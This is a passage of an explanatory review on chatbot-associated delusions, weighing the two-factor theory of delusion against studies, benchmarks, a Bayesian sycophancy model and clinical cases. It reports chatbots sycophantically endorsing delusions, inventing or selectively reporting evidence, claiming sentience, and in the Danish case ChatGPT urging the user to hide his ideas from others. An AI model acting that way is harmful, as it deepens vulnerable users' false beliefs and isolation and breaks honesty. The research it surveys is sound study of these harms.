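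Users' messages had a stronger immediate effect on the chatbot than its messages had on them, but the chatbot's effect faded more slowly. On average, the accumulated influence of the chatbot's messages multiplied by about 1.5 the odds that a user's message would endorse a delusion. The chatbot's earlier messages multiplied by about 3 the odds that it would endorse one again. Mehta and colleagues conclude that chatbots kept delusions going more by staying consistent with their own earlier replies than by agreeing with the user's latest message.

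This is evidence of influence, but it does not prove that the chatbots made the delusions worse. A developing manic episode, for example, might make a user's messages increasingly delusional whatever the chatbot wrote. If the chatbot's replies reflected that change in more detail than the researchers' yes-or-no labels, they would predict the user's later messages without causing them. The labels also record what users wrote, which may not show how firmly they believed it.

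### Tests of later models

Most of the logs came from older chatbots. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested later models on 589 excerpts from 18 users' conversations. Each model received the real conversation up to one of the user's messages and wrote the next reply, which another AI model scored. For the following turn, the researchers went back to the original conversation. The test therefore measures how a model responds to a conversation that has already gone wrong, but not whether better replies would have changed what the user wrote next.

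One category of scores covers endorsing delusions, claiming sentience or impossible abilities, and raising themes such as machines "awakening". The original chatbots' replies showed this behaviour 86.2% of the time, but the researchers had picked the excerpts because those replies were bad. GPT-4o's rate of 50.3% when they reran it on the same excerpts is a fairer baseline. OpenAI's later GPT-5.4 scored 15.6%, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 64.1% and a version of xAI's Grok 4.20 scored about 70%. An extra 100 earlier messages raised the rate by about four percentage points, even after the researchers allowed for how often the chatbot had already behaved this way.

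In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) tested whether models detect a delusion as it develops. In late 2025 they sent 15 models the same 30 messages, one for each day, from a fictional user who was stressed, isolated and short of sleep. The messages moved gradually from mildly odd experiences to psychotic ideas. Human raters judged when each model began to treat the messages as possible signs of a mental health problem. Three Claude 4.5 models did so by day 6, and GPT-4o on day 22. Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and two Gemini 2.5 models never did. Two versions of GPT-5.1 did so by day 14 but never advised the user to take a break from talking to them.

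Each model had only one conversation, so small differences between them mean little. But the large differences in both tests show that chatbots do not all confirm delusions to the same degree. Developers have since released newer models. According to *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), researchers almost never test the apps and websites that people use to talk to chatbots. They usually send messages to the underlying models through a programming interface, where the same model may behave differently.

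### What a chatbot's agreement is worth

A chatbot's agreement can mislead only users who give it some weight. Morrin, Deeley and Pollak (2025), in *Playing with the dials of belief*, argue that a chatbot's replies function as testimony about the world, and that features such as its memory and its manner towards the user affect how much weight that testimony carries. Dohnány and colleagues add that people tend to underestimate how sycophantic chatbots are. A person's confidence is also usually some guide to how reliable they are, but chatbots write fluently and confidently whether or not they are right.

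Evidence that people give AI too much weight is mixed. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which people gave an AI's predictions too little weight, partly because they were overconfident in their own judgement. But if someone asks a chatbot about a cherished theory and it agrees, their trust in the chatbot and their overconfidence in their own judgement both favour the theory.

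People with chatbot-associated delusions often believe they have made a grand discovery. Nine of the 19 logs that Moore and colleagues collected contained pseudoscientific theories, such as ones about faster-than-light travel. Hudon and Stip mention a 47-year-old man who became convinced he had discovered a revolutionary mathematical theory. A chatbot had repeatedly endorsed his ideas, and he kept believing them despite contrary evidence from other sources.

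Suppose, for illustration, that the odds of such a discovery being real are 1 to 10,000. The user asks a chatbot about it four times, and it agrees each time. The user treats each agreement as independent evidence worth 20 to 1, as if the chatbot were 20 times more likely to endorse a real discovery than a mistaken one. Multiplying the prior odds by 20 four times gives 16 to 1 in favour, or a probability of about 94%. What the four agreements are really worth depends on how the chatbot produces them:

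| How the chatbot produces its agreement | What four agreements are worth | Odds that the discovery is real |
|---|---|---|
| It makes four independent judgements, each worth 20 to 1 | 160,000 to 1 | 16 to 1 |
| It makes one judgement worth 20 to 1, then repeats it | 20 to 1 | 1 to 500 |
| It endorses every real discovery and 90% of mistaken ones, judging afresh each time | About 1.5 to 1 | About 1 to 6,600 |
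| It agrees whether or not the discovery is real | 1 to 1 | 1 to 10,000 |

The second row matters even for a chatbot that is not sycophantic. If chatbots tend to repeat what they have already written, as Mehta and colleagues found, then asking again in the same conversation provides little new evidence. The last row describes pure sycophancy. *BASIL* (2025), which proposes a way to measure sycophancy, gives the example of a model that estimates a claim's probability at 0.7, then raises the estimate to 0.95 after learning only that the user believes the claim. The increase comes from the user's own opinion, so the user would be wrong to count it as further support. *Folie à 1* goes further and argues that people who think they trust a chatbot are only trusting themselves.

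A user can make the chatbot's opinion more informative by hiding which answer they want. A comment on *Folie à Machine*, a post on the forum LessWrong, recommends presenting the idea as someone else's, preferably someone the user doubts. If the chatbot still praises the idea, that praise is slightly better evidence for it, because agreeing with the user would now mean criticising it.

### A faulty evaluator or bad evidence

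The user who arrives at 16 to 1 has applied Bayes' rule correctly but misjudged the chatbot's reliability. Many people without an impairment could make the same mistake about an unfamiliar technology. Misleading evidence can lead someone who evaluates beliefs soundly to the same false belief as someone whose evaluation is impaired, but the standard theory counts only the impairment as factor two.

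Showing the user that the chatbot also praises obviously worthless theories, or the opposite of their own, should distinguish the two explanations. A user whose belief evaluation works should then discount all four agreements and return to odds of 1 to 10,000. If they remain just as certain, the chatbot's agreement no longer explains the belief. By Langdon's standard for secondaries, this abnormal persistence would make the belief a delusion. No one appears to have tried this test with people who have chatbot-associated delusions.

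A chatbot might also affect how people evaluate beliefs without damaging their ability to do so. In the fact-checking experiment, people put in less effort when the AI was confident, though they could presumably still check claims as well as before. Pollak, Morrin and Shanahan (2026), in *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence*, suggest that chatbots may do more harm by changing how people form beliefs than by changing any particular belief. Chatbots could also interfere with counter-evidence. If a user mentions a friend's objection, the chatbot might supply a reason to dismiss it before the user has considered it properly.

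During a long series of conversations with a chatbot, it may be hard to tell whether a person has stopped checking ideas or cannot check them. The difference should become clearer when the conversations stop. If the chatbot was the main cause, the belief should weaken once the user spends time with people who dispute it, as it does in some secondaries after they leave the primary. The first published case report of new psychosis associated with a chatbot, by Pierre and colleagues, offers only limited evidence on this. According to Augustin and colleagues, the patient relapsed after going back to the chatbot but had also stopped taking antipsychotic medication, so either change could explain the relapse.

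## What the account leaves unexplained, and what rival accounts say

If a chatbot can badly mislead people who have no impairment, delusions reinforced by chatbots may not need a second factor. The best support for this objection is a mathematical model in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, by Kartik Chandra and colleagues. Its simulated users reason by Bayes' rule without mistakes, and many still become almost certain of something false.

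### How a perfect reasoner goes wrong

The model concerns a question with two possible answers, such as whether vaccines are safe or dangerous. In the simulations the true answer is "safe", and the user starts out undecided. Each round of conversation has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion, which she picks at random in proportion to her current beliefs. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 70% of the time.
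2. The chatbot privately draws two pieces of evidence, like headlines from the day's news. Each has a 60% chance of pointing to the true answer.
3. The chatbot reports one piece of evidence. In an impartial reply, it picks one at random and reports it accurately. In a sycophantic reply, it reports whatever would most strengthen the opinion the user has just stated, even if that means inventing it.
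4. The user updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule, on the assumption that the chatbot is impartial.

Chandra and colleagues varied the share of sycophantic replies from none to all, and simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level. They counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the false answer.

A single report multiplies the odds by only 1.5, but if the user hears twelve more reports on one side than on the other, the odds go from even to about 130 to 1. A user who leans towards the wrong answer will state it more often, and a sycophantic chatbot will then give her more evidence for it.

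With an impartial chatbot, users almost never became sure of the false answer. The share who did rose with sycophancy, reaching half when every reply was sycophantic. Even 10% sycophancy raised the share significantly. A chatbot that invented evidence at random also misled some users, but at every level it misled fewer than a sycophantic one did.

Making the chatbot truthful reduced the problem without removing it, because a truthful chatbot can still choose which facts to report. If the user says vaccines are dangerous, then under the model's settings at least one of the two pieces of evidence will support her 64% of the time, and a truthful sycophant will always report one that does. An impartial chatbot would report supporting evidence only 40% of the time. The user takes the selected facts for a random sample, so she gives them too much weight.

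Warning users that the chatbot might be sycophantic also helped. Warned users estimated how sycophantic it was as they went along, and they became sure of the false answer much less often than unwarned users. When between 10% and 50% of replies were sycophantic, they still became sure of it more often than users of an impartial chatbot. Above that level, the flattery was so obvious that they learned to ignore it. Combining the two remedies did not solve the problem either. Truthful chatbots misled warned users more often than chatbots that invented evidence, probably because selective reporting is harder to detect.

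These results do not all count equally against factor two. Probability theory limits how often a Bayesian can go wrong if she has an accurate picture of her source, as the warned user does. If she starts from even odds, she will become 99% sure of a falsehood in no more than about 1% of conversations, averaged over the levels of sycophancy she thought possible. A rate of 1% would matter a great deal for a product with hundreds of millions of users, but the much higher rates in the model depend on the user's mistaken belief that the chatbot is impartial.

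### From simulated users to patients

The model shows that a person can become certain of a falsehood without reasoning badly, but not that patients became deluded this way. Its simulated users also differ from patients in important ways.

The simulated user starts at even odds, but most delusional ideas are very improbable. If she started at 1 to 10,000, she would need 35 more reports for the idea than against it. She would also hardly ever state the idea, so the chatbot would have little chance to agree with it, and something else would have to bring the idea to mind.

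She also gets information only from the chatbot. Suppose she has reached odds of 130 to 1 and then hears from friends whose testimony counts 1,000 to 1 against the idea. Her odds fall to about 1 to 8, and she gives up the idea, which a deluded person would not do. The model therefore explains unwarranted certainty but not resistance to strong evidence, which is the other half of the definition of a delusion.

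The simulated chatbot is also simpler than a real one. It responds only to the user's latest opinion, whereas Mehta and colleagues found that real chatbots sustained delusional content mainly by staying consistent with their own earlier replies.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reports an online experiment in which people tried to discover a hidden rule with the help of an AI. The default behaviour of a popular chatbot made them more confident but brought them no closer to the right answer. This is some evidence for the mechanism, although people care much less about a rule in an experiment than about their own place in the universe.

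The model doesn't fit two well-known cases as well. Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, came to believe that he was trapped in a false universe. Allan Brooks believed that he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery. According to Chandra and colleagues, both men eventually suspected their chatbots of sycophancy but kept spiralling. An ideal reasoner with the same suspicion would usually have discounted what the chatbot said. Their persistence might be a sign of factor two, but they might also have wanted the beliefs to be true.

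### What brings the idea to mind

In Capgras delusion, a missing bodily response comes first and suggests the idea of an impostor. Many chatbot-associated delusions have no such obvious beginning. Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues (2026), in *An Echo Chamber of One*, report that most cases start with everyday use and develop gradually, and that hallucinations are rare.

In August 2026, psychiatrists in Denmark described a man in his twenties with no personal or family history of mental illness. He was under strain because he had a master's thesis to finish, a close relative was dying, and both his parents had recently learned that they were seriously ill. Three months before he went into hospital, he gave ChatGPT about 200 pages of his diary and asked for a psychological assessment. He later said of the reply, "It felt as though it knew me."

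Over the next four weeks, he came to believe that he belonged to a secret resistance movement that could predict the stock market and so protect Europe from American tariffs. ChatGPT endorsed these ideas and connected them with events in the news. It also urged him to keep them from people who did not understand him. He contacted several politicians and spent two days wandering around the grounds of the Danish parliament before his family took him to hospital. The psychiatrists diagnosed a single manic episode with psychotic symptoms. They believe ChatGPT helped cause it, but acknowledge not knowing what would have happened without it.

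Sleep loss is one of several candidates for factor one in cases like this, since it can produce strange experiences. The 26-year-old woman described by Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025), in *You're Not Crazy*, had no earlier psychosis or mania but had slept too little before both of her psychotic episodes. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* suggests that chatbots may disturb sleep, because they are always available, and may increase social withdrawal. If so, heavy use could produce odd experiences and cut users off from people who would question them. Sleep loss is a weaker candidate for the Danish man. His family noticed him sleeping less at one point, but his smartwatch recorded about eight hours of sleep on most nights.

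Mania fits his case better. Elation can make ordinary events seem significant, and the idea that one has been chosen for an important task would explain that feeling. But his family first noticed his elation about eight weeks before he went into hospital, roughly when the delusions were forming, so the mania could have prompted the delusions, or exciting conversations about a secret mission could have intensified the mania.

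Alternatively, a startling conversation may be enough to prompt the delusional idea. If a chatbot describes a man's inner life with uncanny accuracy, he may be surprised and infer that the chatbot has special insight or that he is a special person, since either would explain the accuracy. This is a legitimate abductive inference, but the experience behind it is not abnormal, because many people have had remarkable conversations with chatbots. Sometimes no inference is needed, because the chatbot states the idea and the user accepts it.

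A two-factor theorist can reply that the secondary in folie à deux also gets the idea from someone else. Factor one would then be whatever brings the idea to mind, including another person's words. This extension is reasonable, but it makes the theory less informative. The standard procedure is to look first for an impairment that would produce an abnormal experience. If any conversation can count as factor one instead, it is hard to imagine a case that lacks it.

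The extension may be unnecessary for some patients. Julia Sheffield, who worked on a study of patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, says in *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (Psychiatric News, 2026) that developing psychosis is "confusing and odd" and that people need to make sense of it. She thinks this makes them vulnerable to chatbots because they are "hungry for answers". On this account, the abnormal experience comes first, as in the standard theory, and the chatbot helps the patient explain it.

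### Why most users do not become deluded

Two-factor theorists argue for a second factor by pointing to people who have the first but no delusion. By the same reasoning, a chatbot's agreement cannot be enough by itself to cause a delusion, because most people who use agreeable chatbots do not become deluded.

OpenAI estimated in 2025 that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. Au Yeung and colleagues caution that the figure does not show whether these symptoms were related to the chatbot. Many people would have had such symptoms anyway. The psychiatrist John Torous told the Harvard Gazette, in *what to make of ai psychosis* (2026), that news reports had led him to expect a wave of patients, but it never came. Nielsen and Osler argue in *Rethinking AI Psychosis* that if chatbots could induce psychosis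 in previously well people, clinicians would probably be seeing many more cases.

The best clinical figures so far come from a study by Zachary Bergson and colleagues at Vanderbilt, published in *JAMA Psychiatry* in October 2026. According to Psychiatric News, they searched the records of 215,712 patients who received mental health care there between December 2022 and April 2026 and classified 28 (0.013%) as having psychosis linked to chatbot use. For 61% of the 28, it was their first episode of psychosis. The chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 64% and was the object of the delusion in another 21%, but it rarely set off new symptoms.

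The researchers found another 28 patients who had delusions about AI but no recorded use of it. Technology has long featured in delusions. In 1810, a London patient named James Tilly Matthews believed that a machine called an "air loom" was influencing him. A delusion about a chatbot therefore does not prove that a chatbot contributed to it.

The amplifier figure fits the proposal that chatbots weaken people's checking of ideas they already have. But someone whose psychosis is getting worse may also use a chatbot more, and *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* considers it equally plausible that existing vulnerability leads to heavy use, which then makes the condition worse. The predominance of first episodes is also hard to interpret, because people having a first episode tend to be young, and young people may use chatbots more.

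Records from a single medical centre cannot show how common the problem is among chatbot users, because they include only people who sought psychiatric care. They also depend on what clinicians wrote down. The Danish man mentioned ChatGPT when he arrived at the hospital, but nobody followed it up. His psychiatrist learned how important it had been only after the man contacted a journalist, about six months after his discharge. A search of his original notes might have missed his case. The Vanderbilt researchers also used a rating system that nobody had clinically validated.

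The timing of the cases is similarly ambiguous. Twenty-four of the 28 appeared after OpenAI released GPT-4o, a notably sycophantic model, in May 2024. But more than half of the study period came after that date, and both chatbot use and clinicians' awareness of the problem were growing.

Most users are clearly unharmed, even if the true number of cases is much higher, but this doesn't show that the others have impaired belief evaluation. A fair comparison needs people with the same exposure, and someone who asks a chatbot for recipes has had nothing like the Danish man's experience. Au Yeung and colleagues point out that there are no good data on people who use chatbots intensively without apparent harm. Chance may also matter. In the Bayesian model, identical users talk to identical chatbots, and some become sure of the truth while others become sure of the falsehood. A few early replies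 can cause this difference.

### Whether these are delusions at all

Some users may have over-valued ideas rather than delusions. For example, someone might leave a job to work on a theory that a chatbot has praised, but admit when pressed that the theory might be wrong. This belief is unreasonable but still open to argument, so explaining it does not require a severe impairment of belief evaluation.

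The belief that a chatbot is conscious shows how hard it is to distinguish delusions from other beliefs. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) suggests that this belief may be a delusion if someone holds it rigidly against repeated counter-evidence and it damages their life, for instance by leading to a divorce. But Au Yeung and colleagues cite a 2026 poll in which roughly 10% to 20% of American adults said they believed AI systems were already conscious. Most of these people are presumably not deluded, and whether the belief is a delusion depends on how the person responds to reasons for doubt.

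The two-factor theory can account for over-valued ideas if they result from a milder failure to check beliefs. If chatbots mainly make people check their beliefs less, they should usually lead to over-valued ideas and only occasionally to delusions. The chatbot proposal would then explain the many milder cases better than the few that end in hospital.

Lucy Osler makes a different challenge in *Hallucinating with AI*, arguing that delusions can be distributed between a person and a chatbot. She draws on the theory of distributed cognition, which holds that thinking can extend beyond the brain to include tools and other people. The standard example is Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who relies on a notebook to remember addresses, so that on this view the notebook is part of his memory.

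This can happen when the chatbot introduces an error. In Osler's example, a version of Otto who relies on a chatbot asks for his favourite places in New York, and its list includes a museum that does not exist, so he now "remembers" somewhere he has never been. It can also happen when the chatbot builds on the user's existing false belief. Jaswant Singh Chail, the man who told his Replika companion that he planned to kill the Queen, believed he was an assassin from the *Star Wars* universe. The chatbot helped him think through his plan, as a notebook might, but it also told him that it loved him and was impressed. Osler thinks this combination of tool and apparent companion makes chatbots unusually seductive.

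Osler uses "delusion" broadly, to include false beliefs and memories that no clinician would diagnose, so her account covers more than the two-factor theory is meant to explain. The two accounts are compatible for a case like Chail's. Chail also heard voices, which could be the first factor, and the chatbot could have sustained the belief while he alone held it. Osler's account mainly adds a reason to study the conversation as well as the patient. It does not explain why some users accept a chatbot's elaborations while others dismiss them.

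Nielsen and Osler go further and question whether explanations of delusion should focus on belief. They work in phenomenology, the philosophical study of the structure of experience. In their view, people's sense of what is real depends on sharing a world with others, whose different perspectives sometimes correct their own. A chatbot has no perspective of its own, but it can seem to share the user's. Over time, the user may become entrenched in a private world that still feels shared. Nielsen and Osler call this "existential drift".

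Existential drift can occur without psychosis or any delusional belief. It changes the background against which ideas seem plausible, so a failure to check a particular idea would be only part of the problem. In Bayesian terms, this might be a gradual change in many prior probabilities, although Nielsen and Osler would probably find that description too narrow. They call their account of how the drift happens speculative, and nobody has yet measured the drift.

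Their account may also need something like a second factor. They think a person probably needs certain predispositions to go from drift to psychosis, which they describe as a state in which someone can no longer suspend their own perspective and see things as others would. This inability resembles the difficulty setting a belief aside that Langdon suspected in folie à deux.

### Observations that would separate the accounts

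The explanations make different predictions about what happens before, during and after heavy chatbot use. A person could fit more than one column of this table, because an illness might impair belief evaluation.

| Observation | Impaired belief evaluation | Sound evaluation, misleading evidence | An illness that would have developed anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot use stops and other people offer counter-evidence | The belief persists | The belief soon fades | The belief follows the course of the illness |
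| Tests of how well the person updates unrelated beliefs | Poor results | Normal results | Results vary with the illness |
| Timing of changes in mood and sleep | No particular order | They follow the delusion, if they occur | They come before the delusion, and perhaps before heavy use |
| Comparison with equally heavy users who are well | They evaluate beliefs better | They differ in prior beliefs, other sources of information or luck | They have fewer early signs of illness |

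Au Yeung and colleagues recommend that clinicians ask patients how they respond to periods without the chatbot, but the answers will need careful interpretation. The Danish man recovered within weeks of leaving hospital and never took the antipsychotic his doctors prescribed. His recovery is weak evidence that getting away from ChatGPT was enough, because he kept using it in hospital and his mania was also passing. He later said that he had still been psychotic when he was discharged and had known what to say to get out. Researchers who rely on a patient's word that a belief has faded could be misled in the same way as his doctors.

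Chat logs could help establish the order of events. Researchers could compare the dates of the first delusional messages with smartwatch sleep records and with what relatives noticed. The logs would also show whether the user or the chatbot first mentioned each part of the delusion. Researchers would have to test a large group of heavy users and follow them over time to find out whether belief evaluation was poor before the illness, because tests done afterwards cannot show this.

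If Osler is right that a delusion can depend on a particular history of conversation, it should weaken when the user loses that history, even if they keep talking to an equally agreeable chatbot. Testing for existential drift would require interviews about how real and shared the world feels. If Nielsen and Osler are right, some heavy users should feel estranged from other people without holding any delusional belief, and some patients should still feel estranged after giving up their delusions.
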